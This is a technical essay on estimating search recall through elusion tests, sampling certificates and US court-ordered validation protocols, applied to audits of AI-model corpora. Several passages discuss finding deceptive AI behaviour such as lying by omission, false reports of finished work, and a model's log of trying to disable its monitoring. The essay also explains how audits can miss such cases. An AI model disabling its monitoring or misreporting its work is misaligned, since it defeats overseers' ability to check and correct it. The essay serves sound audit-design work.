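| | Accepted | Rejected | Unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
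| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

An auditor who sampled only the unread documents would take the 250,000 accepted documents at face value:

recall ≈ 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) ≈ 76%

With all three samples, the estimate is

recall ≈ 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) ≈ 37%

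The article's own table misprints the total of relevant documents as 530,000, but its recall calculation uses the correct 605,000.

Nearly all of the drop comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only for the 25,000 wrongly accepted documents would still give 74 percent. The example assumes that readers recognise only 225,000 (43 percent) of the 525,000 relevant documents they see, which is below average for the studies above but within their range. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests of what the other side hands over, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

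The two-sample certificate extends to three groups. The auditor needs a lower limit *L* on relevant documents among the accepted ones, and upper limits *H₁* and *H₂* on those among the rejected and unread ones:

recall ≥ *L* / (*L* + *H₁* + *H₂*)

If the auditor splits a 5 percent chance of error equally among the samples, Forrest's numbers give limits of about 217,000, 336,000 and 111,000, and a certified recall of 33 percent.

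The extra sample usually takes little labeling because the rejected group is much smaller than the unread one. In the rare-risk version, accurate readers would reject 99,700 candidates. If a sample of 3,000 of these contains no relevant documents, the upper bound on relevant documents in the rejected group is about 100. The same result from a sample of 3,000 unread documents would give an upper bound of 9,900 for the unread group.

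### Elusion tests in an Irish lawsuit

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared elusion tests with a broader sample in a real case. The administrators of a collapsed Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for about a billion dollars. Ten barristers searched 169,000 of the company's documents for material that the auditors had requested. They handled each group of requests twice, once with a commercial review tool and once with a tool designed by Grossman and Cormack. They stopped when fewer than 5 percent of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200.

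An independent reader then labelled a sample of 5,600 documents for each request without seeing the earlier decisions. Because the study compared two reviews, it had eleven groups instead of three. The sample held 400 documents from each of ten groups, defined by which review had found a document and how the barristers had labelled it, and 1,600 that neither review had reached. For the commercial tool, the researchers also ran the elusion test that its maker recommends. The original barristers labelled the elusion sample first, and an independent reader then labelled it again. These are the resulting estimates of the commercial tool's recall:

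| Request | Elusion sample, original barristers | Same elusion sample, independent reader | Blind sample from all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The barristers' elusion test gave recall estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample did on five requests, and 14 points lower on request 4. Using an independent reader didn't reliably improve the elusion test, because the sample still left out everything the barristers had rejected. For request 9, two readings of the same documents gave recall estimates of 91 and 40 percent. A few changed labels can cause a difference that large when a sample contains few relevant documents.

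The exact size of the overstatement is uncertain. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, covers the same lawsuit but gives different blind-sample figures for the commercial tool. For request 3 it gives 88 percent instead of 69, which shrinks the gap with the elusion test from 20 points to one. For request 9 it gives 59 percent, which still leaves a gap of 32 points. Neither paper explains the difference. The formula that O'Halloran and colleagues print also includes no weighting by group size, which is needed when samples of equal size are drawn from groups of unequal size.

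The researchers had an interest in the result. Grossman and Cormack co-wrote both papers, and the team wanted to persuade the court that its tool was at least as good as the commercial one. The case settled before anyone could draw blind samples for the other four requests. Still, the elusion test gave different results when the reader changed, and that finding doesn't depend on which tool was better.

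### A perfect score on the discards

The law firm Redgrave found an equally large gap in June 2026 when it compared two reviews of about 45,000 documents. Keeling summarises the comparison in *Results Are In*. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements. Mentioning opioid sales was not enough. In one review, 24 people read documents that an active-learning tool selected. In the other, a generative AI tool applied the rule, with about 18 hours of a lawyer's time.

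The active-learning tool checked a sample of the documents it had discarded, found none that were relevant and reported 100 percent recall. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, an expert who had not seen either review's decisions then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and marked 73 as relevant. Measured against those labels, the human team's recall was 64 percent.

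That is about 47 documents out of 73, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 52 to 75 percent. The gap is much too large for the small sample to explain. The working paper, which ACEDS quotes, explains that the team had read relevant documents and rejected them, so those documents were no longer among the discards. The tool also learned from each wrong rejection, which could push similar documents down the ranking. A team that misunderstands one kind of case may therefore see fewer and fewer examples of it.

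Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that its reviewers, who did the human review, didn't know they were in a study, which makes it less likely that they behaved unusually. But the companies involved have a commercial stake. Relativity sells both tools, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises the study with the promise of a "98% reduction in review hours". Those interests are relevant mainly to the comparison between the AI and the human team. Redgrave reported the failure of the discard check even though it reflects badly on one of Relativity's products.

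A random sample of the whole collection works well at this prevalence of 7.3 percent. In the rare-risk version of the running example, 1,000 random documents would contain 0.13 relevant ones on average, so an auditor would need the three separate samples instead.

### Correcting for a language model's errors

Audits for rare risks often have to rely on a language model's labels. The generative tool in the Redgrave study caught 88 percent of the documents the expert marked relevant, more than the 24 people did. That is about 64 of 73 documents, which gives 95 percent confidence that the tool catches at least about 79 percent of such documents. Smaller tests, such as the literature-screening check with only 11 relevant sources, leave more uncertainty.

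If the auditor knows how often a labeller errs, the estimate can be corrected. Let *e* be the true elusion rate, *s* the share of relevant documents that the labeller flags, and *f* the share of irrelevant documents that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

and rearranging gives

*e* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It fails for a rare risk because of false alarms. Judging by the Redgrave figures, the generative tool flagged about 17 percent of the irrelevant documents, which would mean roughly 50,000 false alarms in a sample of 297,000. Even a labeller that wrongly flagged one irrelevant document in 1,000 would produce about 300. To subtract them accurately enough to detect an elusion rate of one in 99,000, the auditor would have to know *f*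 to within about one in 100,000.

Having an expert read every flagged document is simpler. With 300 flags this takes a few hours, and the only false alarms left among the confirmed hits are documents the expert wrongly accepted. The auditor then has to correct only for relevant documents that the model failed to flag.

Suppose a search found 300 relevant documents and a clean sample limits the misses to 100, which certifies 75 percent recall. If the labeller recognises only some relevant documents, the 100 is really a limit on missed documents that it would recognise. If those are at least 80 percent of all the missed documents, the full limit is 100 / 0.8 = 125, and

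recall ≥ 300 / (300 + 125) ≈ 71%

The auditor also has to confirm the 300. If an expert rejects 30 of them, certified recall falls to 270 / 395, or 68 percent.

So far the 80 percent is an assumption. An auditor who wants to support it with data must reserve part of the permitted error for that test. To show with 97.5 percent confidence that a labeller catches at least 80 percent of relevant documents, the auditor needs it to catch 17 out of 17 drawn at random. The clean sample's limit must then also hold with 97.5 percent confidence, which raises the limit from 100 to about 123. Dividing by 0.8 gives 154, so certified recall is about 66 percent.

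### Disguised cases and shared blind spots

Those 17 documents should be a random draw from the relevant documents that the search missed. The auditor doesn't have a list of the missed documents, so in practice people test labellers on known examples, which tend to be easier to label.

Imagine a model that recognises 95 percent of plain lies and 20 percent of disguised ones, such as a report in which every sentence is true but the order hides a failed test. If 80 percent of the test examples are plain, the model catches 80 percent of them overall. The search has already found most of the plain lies, so suppose that 80 percent of the missed documents are disguised. The model catches only 35 percent of those missed documents:

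0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35

The limit of 100 should then become 286 instead of 125, which lowers certified recall from 71 percent to 51 percent. The audit sample looks equally clean in both cases, so the auditor can't detect the difference from it.

For a rare risk, having an expert check a small sample of the documents the model rejected isn't enough to show that the model missed hardly any relevant ones, as the audit was meant to do. If the expert reads 1,000 of the 297,000 documents that the model called irrelevant and finds no relevant ones, there could still be up to about 890 among the rest.

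Planting disguised cases in the labeller's batch is more useful, because it gives a catch rate for each kind of disguise. If the rate for one kind is 20 percent, the auditor can apply it to every missed document. This raises the limit on missed documents from 100 to 500, and the auditor can then certify recall of 37.5 percent. The assumption is pessimistic for the planted kinds but may not be for others.

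The problem is worse when the searcher and the labeller resemble each other. In the extreme case, the same language model does both jobs with the same prompt. It has already labelled every excluded document irrelevant, so it will label every document in the elusion sample irrelevant too, and estimated recall will be 100 percent however many relevant documents it missed.

If the search model and the labelling model share training data or a developer, they may miss mostly the same relevant documents. Suppose a collection has 1,000 relevant documents, and the search finds 900. The labelling model recognises 90 percent of relevant documents overall but only 10 of the 100 that the search missed, because both models fail to recognise documents disguised in the same ways. Even if the labelling model checked every document the search excluded, the auditor would estimate recall at 900 / 910, or 99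 percent, when it is actually 90 percent.

An auditor can reduce the overlap between the search's errors and the labelling model's errors by using a labelling model from another developer, writing its prompt from the relevance rule without looking at the search, and having people label part of the sample. These steps don't guarantee that the errors are independent, because the evidence that exposes a lie may be in a file that no labeller has seen. For agent logs, giving the labeller the test results and file changes along with the agent's own account may help more than adding another model.

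### Blinding, double labelling and expert adjudication

Readers of an elusion sample usually know that the review is nearly over and that the documents are supposed to be irrelevant. Harbison and colleagues argue that these readers also have a reason to judge relevance more strictly than before, since every relevant document they find lowers the reported recall. One request in the Irish case was worded so vaguely that readers could justify rejecting almost any document, and its two elusion tests gave recall estimates of 98 and 100 percent.

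To blind the labellers and remove the cue, the auditor mixes accepted, rejected and unread documents in random order and hides all earlier decisions. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, also build the blinded labels into the review itself, so that the people labelling for the test work under the same conditions as the people searching. These conditions seem to matter, since Harbison and colleagues observed that barristers who received batches rich in relevant documents were more inclined to accept borderline ones.

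Blinding doesn't make labels correct or consistent. In the Irish project, each barrister also labelled a tenth of a partner's documents. Agreement ranged from 56 to 97 percent, and on one request it was 89 percent for one pair and 56 percent for another. When the barristers used a four-level scale on about 2,400 documents for one request, 113 got the highest rating from one partner and "not relevant" from the other. Standards also drifted. One barrister was still accepting 97 percent of a batch when two colleagues at the same stage were accepting 15 and 3 percent. The shared documents quickly revealed the drift but didn't stop it.

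For a rare risk, the percentage of agreement between labellers means little. If two people each mark five of 1,000 documents as relevant and have none in common, they still agree on 99 percent of the documents. The auditor should report how many of one labeller's relevant documents the other also marked.

Double labelling can catch more relevant documents if either labeller's flag is enough to send a document to an expert. Two labellers who each recognise 80 percent of the relevant documents, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will together recognise 96 percent. But if there are 15 percent that neither can recognise, and each recognises 94 percent of the rest, each still catches about 80 percent overall, while the pair catches only about 85. Each also flags 94 percent of the relevant documents that the other flags, so estimating each labeller's recall from their agreement would give 94 percent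 instead of 80. Capture-recapture overstates recall for the same reason.

Having an expert settle disagreements gives the labels more authority but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In five Irish reviews, solicitors who knew the case well checked the shared documents and agreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers agreed with one another. An adjudicator is most useful for applying a written rule that a labeller has forgotten or misread. When the rule is unclear, the adjudicator mostly adds another interpretation.

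The Redgrave expert also changed some of his labels. After the blind test, he reviewed 151 documents that he had called irrelevant and the AI had called relevant, this time seeing the AI's reasons. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved another six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, his first reading had caught at most 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88 percent, about the same as the AI's score against his labels.

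Keeling emphasises that the expert kept most of his original labels and so didn't simply defer to the AI. Cameron replies that nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive, and that the second look could only add relevant documents the AI had found. It couldn't add ones that both the AI and the expert had overlooked, and nobody asked the expert to reconsider documents he had marked relevant. Counting the ten changes therefore can't lower the AI's recall, which rises from about 64 of 73 to 74 of 83, or 89 percent.

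Cameron suggests running the test in both directions, with a second, independent expert checking the first. An auditor can run a smaller version, in which the expert labels each document before seeing any model's reasoning, then reviews the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The auditor keeps the labels from before and after this review. If certified recall is 75 percent with the first set and 60 percent with the second, the auditor should report both figures.

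## Validation protocols that courts have ordered or approved

American courts have been deciding since 2012 how a party to a lawsuit can show that a machine-assisted search was good enough. Their orders are useful to an auditor because the two sides distrust each other and so have to settle in writing who draws the sample, who labels it and who sees the result.

### Why the rules set no recall figure

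Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston's *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) sets out the two main rules. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to certify, after a "reasonable inquiry", that the documents handed over are complete as far as the lawyer knows. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. A judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, which side holds the information, each side's resources, how much the documents matter, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

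These factors don't translate into a percentage. Recall of 75 percent may be reasonable if the missing quarter is mostly copies and would cost a million dollars to find, but unreasonable if another day of searching would find the emails that decide the case.

The *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), published by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, surveys court decisions on technology-assisted review. In one of them, *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the defendant's first review reached 68.5 percent recall, and the defendant continued to about 85 percent after the plaintiff demanded more. The work cost $600,000, and only 3.3 percent of the 322,000 documents were relevant. The court refused the plaintiff's request for a further review and later made the plaintiff pay the defendant's costs.

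### Who chooses the method and who may check it

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first published opinion to accept technology-assisted review. He based his approval on the volume of more than three million documents, cost, the weakness of the alternatives, and the parties' agreement to use a trained model in a process that the plaintiffs could observe. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party search its own documents this way. He also warned against holding trained models to a higher standard than keywords or human readers.

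Courts generally leave the choice of method to the producing party, the side that searches its own files and hands over the results. Judges often cite a principle from The Sedona Conference that the producing party is best placed to choose. In 2016 Peck refused to make New York City use a trained model, although he agreed that such models usually work better than keywords. Cost is the other main argument. In the *Biomet* hip implant litigation (2013), the company used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before applying a model. The plaintiffs wanted the model run on everything, but the judge found that testing their theory would cost at least a million dollars. Some courts have also said that a requesting party can't demand the irrelevant documents used to train a model, because the rules entitle it only to relevant ones.

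Requesting parties reply that they can't see what the search left out. Johnston observed that parties and their lawyers "would rather not know" how much a search missed, because the answer may damage their case and add expense.

Courts usually settle these disputes by asking the requesting party to point to a specific gap in the production. According to The Sedona Conference, plaintiffs have sometimes done so. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), the judge found that the city's reviewers had wrongly labelled five of 20 documents. She saw no defect in the model but still ordered the city to hand over samples of documents that its reviewers had called irrelevant. In a 2022 case about chicken farmers, a company produced few emails, but the defendants' files contained many more involving it. The court ordered the company to explain how it had narrowed its files.

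A search that misses an entire kind of document may leave no such trace, so the requirement is hardest to meet when the failure is most serious. The producing parties have a good case for choosing their own method, since they know their files and pay for the work. Their case against a random sample at the end is weaker, because the sample doesn't interfere with the method and labelling 3,000 documents at a minute each takes about 50 hours.

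### The Broiler Chicken order, step by step

The most influential protocol comes from an antitrust suit in the chicken industry. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, laid down rules for both sides. Maura Grossman, whose research with Cormack appears throughout this subject, served as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to supervise part of a case. The order works as follows:

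1. The producing party discloses how it narrowed the collection and which files it couldn't open. If it uses a trained model, it names the software and describes the training, the sources it will leave out and its quality checks.
2. The other side has seven days to raise concerns and may suggest training examples.
3. The producing party searches until it believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents.
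4. It divides the collection into documents that reviewers accepted, documents that they rejected, and documents that nobody read because of the model's ranking.
5. It draws 500 accepted, 500 rejected and 2,000 unread documents at random. If people read everything, it draws 500 accepted and 2,500 rejected ones.
6. It mixes the samples and hides all earlier decisions. A lawyer who knows the case then labels them.
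7. It scales each sample up to the size of its group and divides the relevant documents found by the estimated total.
8. It gives the other side the recall estimate, a table showing the group and new label of every sampled document, and copies of the relevant ones that the review had missed, except those protected by legal privilege.
9. The parties discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides.

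Under the order, recall of 70 to 80 percent is "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of, an adequate" review. Recall alone doesn't prove that a review is adequate or inadequate. The parties must also read the missed documents and consider whether they are new and important. A review with 65 percent recall could pass if it missed only copies and trivial messages, while one with 85 percent could fail if it missed everything about a key meeting.

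The order requires the labeller to be blind but not independent, so the producing party may choose one of its own lawyers, even one who worked on the original review. The recall estimate covers only the documents left after any keyword cut, because the order assumes that the adequacy of that collection has already been established. Relevant documents that contain none of the keywords therefore don't count as missed.

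Gilbert asks for an estimate of recall but not a confidence interval. This matters a great deal for rare risks. Suppose an auditor applies the protocol to the running example and the readers make no mistakes with the 100,000 candidates. The 2,000 unread documents would contain 0.2 relevant ones on average:

| Relevant documents in the unread sample | Chance | Estimated recall, common risk | Estimated recall, rare risk |
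|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 86% | 6% |
| 2 | 2% | 75% | 3% |

True recall is 97 percent in the common-risk version and 23 percent in the rare-risk version. The protocol would still give the rare-risk search a perfect score four times in five. An exact bound computed from the same clean sample would certify recall of only 2 percent.

### The peanut farmers' protocol

In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia adopted a shorter version of the same protocol in an antitrust suit by peanut farmers. Its *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) repeats the Broiler Chicken wording on 70 to 80 percent recall almost exactly, including the warning that recall in this range doesn't by itself show that a review was adequate. The producing party samples 300 of the documents it accepted, then draws a second sample from the rejected and unread documents,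 which the order combines into one group. The second sample must be large enough to estimate recall to within 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The order refers the parties to Webber's work for the calculation.

Requiring a margin of error for recall itself is a clear improvement, but the order caps the second sample at 2,500 documents. If recall is about 75 percent, a margin of 3 points requires roughly 150 relevant documents in that sample, so at least about 6 percent of the documents left out must be relevant. If the share is lower, the producing party labels 2,500 documents and accepts a wider margin.

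### Testing keyword searches

In 2014, a Los Angeles court treated validation as optional. The city had to produce only the 10,000 documents that its model ranked highest, and the plaintiff would have to pay half the cost of any quality check. In 2018, in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, Judge Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a quality check even though the parties were using only keyword searches.

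The case concerned the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The plaintiffs wanted the company to label a random sample of the documents that contained no keyword, large enough to give 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of how much it would be. Johnston held that the sample was a reasonable inquiry and, given the stakes and the company's resources, proportional. He required the company to hand over any relevant documents in the sample and discuss with the plaintiffs whether to search further. He did not set a threshold for an acceptable result, and said he might consider making the plaintiffs share the cost of later work.

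The ruling establishes that keyword searches also need testing, but the test is weak. A margin of error of 2 percentage points on the excluded set gives little information about recall, and the sample omits documents that matched a keyword but that a reader then rejected. The opinion quotes an article that treats an elusion rate below 5 percent as reassuring without comparing it with the prevalence of relevant documents.

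Later disputes covered more of the ways a review can miss relevant documents. Sidley describes a patent suit over a neck-worn fan in which the parties agreed to sample both the documents that matched no keywords and those that reviewers had rejected. In the *Diisocyanates* antitrust litigation, the defendants planned to estimate recall only for documents that had passed a keyword search. The special master called this "plainly unreasonable" in 2021 because the estimate would not count relevant documents that the keyword search had excluded.

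The defendants eventually reported recall of 74 to 89 percent for the two stages together, and the special master accepted those figures. He also accepted that they hadn't rechecked documents their readers had already labelled, though he acknowledged that this could make recall look higher. He still ordered some defendants to keep reading. In their last batches, 15 and 19 percent of the documents were relevant, and he wanted that share to fall to 10 percent and the new documents to be of little value before they stopped.

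### Disputes over the figures

In the *Domestic Airline Travel* antitrust case, the plaintiffs were able to check United Airlines' reported figures and found a mistake. Shortly before a deadline in 2018, United told them that its search had 85 percent recall and 58 percent precision. Their agreement also required United to hand over the results of the validation sample, from which the plaintiffs calculated 97.4 percent recall and 16.7 percent precision. United then admitted its error, according to The Sedona Conference.

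The search found nearly all the relevant documents, but they made up only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million it returned, according to eDiscovery Daily's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch*. The plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reading the documents, and the court extended discovery by six months.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the parties disagreed on whether to measure recall or elusion and how large a sample to use. The plaintiffs wanted 98 percent confidence with a margin of error of 2 points, which takes about 3,400 labels. OpenAI wanted 95 percent with a margin of 5 points, which takes 385. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman adopted neither proposal, according to Sidley. He required each side to disclose how it validated its searches, how it chose its confidence level, and its end-to-end recall, which covers the whole process. End-to-end recall was the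 more useful measure to require, but without a minimum sample size the estimate could still be very imprecise.

The *Insulin Pricing* litigation produced a more detailed ruling in April 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* reports how Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh decided five disputes between the plaintiffs and Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits:

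| Dispute | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Which labels train the model | All reviewers' labels for most of the review, with notice before any change |
| When to stop | No rule fixed in advance |
| What to sample | The full set of documents subject to the model, as in the Broiler Chicken order |
| Whether to reveal which group each sampled document came from | Too early to decide |
| Recall target | Express Scripts' commitment to aim for 70 percent or more was enough |

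The plaintiffs had proposed a stopping rule like one from the *Uber* litigation. Reviewers would pause to validate once successive batches of the highest-ranked documents were no more than 10 percent relevant. Singh preferred to let Express Scripts decide as the review went on. She sided with the plaintiffs on sampling. Express Scripts wanted the sample to exclude documents that had gone through its quality checks, and Singh was concerned that this could make the recall figure "opaque and potentially unreliable".

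An antitrust suit against the health-care company Zelis and several insurers raised similar issues in 2026. The parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026) of July 6 listed three disputes: whether a party could train a model once and then apply it, how to validate keywords, and how to validate the model. Two weeks later they had settled all three, and in their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) they asked the court to enter an agreed protocol.

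This protocol follows the Broiler Chicken order but uses smaller samples of 400 accepted, 400 rejected and 1,200 unread documents. Reviewers can stop only when no more than 10 to 15 percent of at least 1,000 recently read documents are relevant. They would meet that condition almost at once in the rare-risk version, where 0.3 percent of the candidates are relevant. If estimated recall is at least 70 percent, the parties presume that the review is valid, but they still have to consider what it missed.

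Gilbert's order gave 70 to 80 percent as a rough guide, but 70 has become the number lawyers negotiate over. The Zelis protocol also compares that 70 percent threshold with the estimate of recall rather than a lower bound on recall, so a review whose true recall is just under 70 percent will pass nearly half the time.

### Review by generative AI

In the summer of 2026, one federal district issued two decisions on language models that decide which documents are relevant. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by subscribers, LinkedIn planned to run 25 keyword searches and then have Relativity's generative tool make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, with people checking only samples. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the keyword filtering, make LinkedIn run the tool on all 19 employees' files, and order it to disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human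 checkers.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that she applied the same rules as for any other search. The files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so searching everything would be a substantial burden. The parties' earlier agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. The plaintiffs had shown no specific gap in what LinkedIn produced. However, Beeler told the parties to discuss the keywords, since the plaintiffs could still argue that particular searches were too narrow.

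DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But the plaintiffs never challenged that part of the plan, so Beeler didn't have to decide whether the tool was accurate enough. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only LinkedIn has the documents needed to measure elusion, and the plaintiffs must find a gap before they can ask for the measurement.

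Holland & Knight (2026) argues on behalf of producing parties that AI has made discovery faster and sometimes cheaper, but that collecting and storing the data remains expensive. The firm says companies use AI to reduce the cost of a search, and their opponents shouldn't treat that as a reason to widen it. This is a fair objection to running the tool on several terabytes of files, but a weaker one to disclosing figures that LinkedIn may already have calculated.

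A week later, in *James v. Cerebras*, Illman entered a protocol in which the parties had agreed to much of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs couldn't get. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the protocol includes logs of how each side revises its prompts, 95 percent confidence when sampling the excluded set, and a maximum elusion rate of 3 percent. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) adds that a party combining keywords with AI must compare the results with and without the keyword filter, and let the other side sample what it excluded.

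The disclosures are extensive, but the 3 percent limit is a poor test of recall. In the common-risk version, a search could pass with 9 percent recall, finding 30,000 relevant documents and missing 297,000.

In December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal accepted such tools as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks. LinkedIn gave its tool a larger role.

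### What an auditor can borrow

These rules don't bind someone who audits an AI model, but several of the practices would help. Before the search begins, the auditor and the developer can agree on the collection, the relevance rule, the groups to sample, the number of labels and the permitted chance of error. They should also agree that the auditor will have access to the excluded documents, because the LinkedIn plaintiffs found that asking during the search was too late. Courts are already applying written sampling plans to AI logs. Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* discusses an order of August 10, 2026, that governs how a company samples its subscribers' private prompts and outputs.

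The prompt log in the Cerebras protocol is also worth copying. Such a log shows when a team tried each prompt and whether it had already seen any audit labels, so an outsider can check that the team kept its design labels and audit labels apart.

The Broiler Chicken, peanut and Zelis protocols all hide earlier decisions from the labeller, but they let the producing party's own lawyer do the labelling. A model audit should be stricter and use a labeller who works for neither the developer nor the search team. The choice of labeller can matter a lot. In the Irish lawsuit, one recall estimate fell from 91 to 40 percent when a second reader labelled the same elusion sample.

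The auditor can also disclose the sample in a table listing each document's ID, group and label. Outsiders could then recalculate recall, as the airline plaintiffs did. If the text is private or describes biological weapons, the auditor can publish the table and let only a vetted second expert read the documents. The Zelis protocol lets a party conceal whether a missed document came from the rejected or the unread group. An audit should disclose the group, because it shows whether the readers or the search missed the document.

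Reading the missed documents may be the most valuable practice. In a sample of 3,000 from the 9,900,000 excluded documents, each relevant document found represents about 3,300 relevant ones. The loss may be minor if the document is nearly identical to others already in the corpus, but if it is the first example of lying by omission that anyone has seen, the auditor should search for more and test the new search with a fresh sample.

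A developer could abuse this judgement by dismissing every missed document as marginal after seeing it. To prevent that, the auditor can list the known kinds of case beforehand and count every missed document in the recall figure, however marginal it seems.

### What a lawsuit has that a model audit lacks

Litigation gives the opposing party a strong reason to find mistakes. The airline plaintiffs recalculated United's figures because they had to read the results, and the plaintiffs in the chicken farmers' case could compare one company's emails with another's. In a model audit, the developer may have hired the auditor, and both may prefer a clean result. The developer could pay a second team to look, by any method, for relevant documents that the first team missed. Any such documents would reveal faults in the first search, but they couldn't establish its recall.

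The Broiler Chicken protocol can leave "substantially complete" undefined because the special master will decide if the parties disagree. Without someone in that role, a developer and an auditor could argue about the phrase indefinitely, so they need to name an arbiter or state in advance what result will require more searching. A judge can also order a company to open its files. If a developer refuses to let an auditor sample the excluded set, the auditor may only be able to report the refusal.

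The courts' tolerance for missed documents is the hardest part to apply to AI audits. A search that found 30,000 relevant documents with 75 percent recall has missed 10,000. Lawyers can often accept this because many documents prove the same fact and finding the rest costs money. For an auditor, those 10,000 could include all 500 documents about one kind of deception. The special master in *Diisocyanates* recognised a similar problem, writing that recall alone is "of limited utility" for judging whether a party has searched properly for rare documents.

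Sometimes a single document matters, such as the only log in which a model tried to disable its own monitoring. Lawyers look for decisive documents too, and their protocols require them to consider the importance of what the search missed, but they can inspect only the missed documents that fall in the sample. If the model's log were among the 9,900,000 excluded documents, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a one in 3,300 chance of containing it. An auditor worried about such a case would do better to search for it directly, for example by looking for every command that could switch off the monitoring.

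## What a complete corpus does and does not show about the model

The court protocols measure the share of relevant documents that a search found. An auditor of a model's internals also needs to know what share of the relevant kinds of case the corpus includes and what share of the model's relevant internal features the auditor has identified. Finding a high share of the relevant documents doesn't guarantee a high share of either.

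### How 95 percent recall can leave out a whole kind

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents about deception and the search finds 9,500 of them:

| Kind of case | Relevant documents | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6,000 | 5,930 | 99% |
| False reports of finished work | 2,500 | 2,430 | 97% |
| Flattery | 1,200 | 1,140 | 95% |
| Lying by omission | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

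If a search misses *M* documents in total, its recall for any one kind of document is at least 1 − *M*/*m*, where *m* is the number of documents of that kind. With 500 missing, recall is at least 92 percent for fraud and at least 58 percent for flattery. The bound guarantees nothing for lying by omission, or for any other kind with 500 documents or fewer.

A search would almost never miss a whole kind of document by chance. If it had a 5 percent chance of missing each document, independently of the rest, it would miss all three documents of a three-document kind only once in 8,000 cases. Whole kinds go missing because their documents share a trait that makes them hard to find, such as unusual vocabulary or great length.

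The share of kinds found also depends on how the auditor divides them. The table has four kinds and the corpus includes three, or 75 percent. If the auditor split fraud into ten kinds, all of them in the corpus, the share would rise to 12 out of 13, or 92 percent, even though the documents were the same. The auditor should fix the list before the search and publish it. A published taxonomy is a good starting point. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses one from 1991 with 16 types of deception, including exaggeration, evasion, forgery and partial truth.

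### What a certificate for each kind costs

An auditor can certify recall for every kind of relevant document from one random sample of the excluded set. The auditor records the kind of each relevant document in the sample, then calculates a separate certificate from each kind's counts.

Suppose the 30,000 relevant documents found in the common-risk version fall into four kinds, and the auditor wants to certify 75 percent recall for each:

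| Kind of case | Found | Most misses allowed | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20,000 | 6,667 | 4,400 |
| False reports of finished work | 8,000 | 2,667 | 11,100 |
| Flattery | 1,900 | 633 | 46,800 |
| Lying by omission | 100 | 33 | 890,000 |

Certifying 75 percent recall for the whole corpus took only 3,000 clean labels. The number of labels needed to cover every kind depends on the rarest kind, because for that kind the auditor has to rule out more than 33 misses among 9,900,000 documents.

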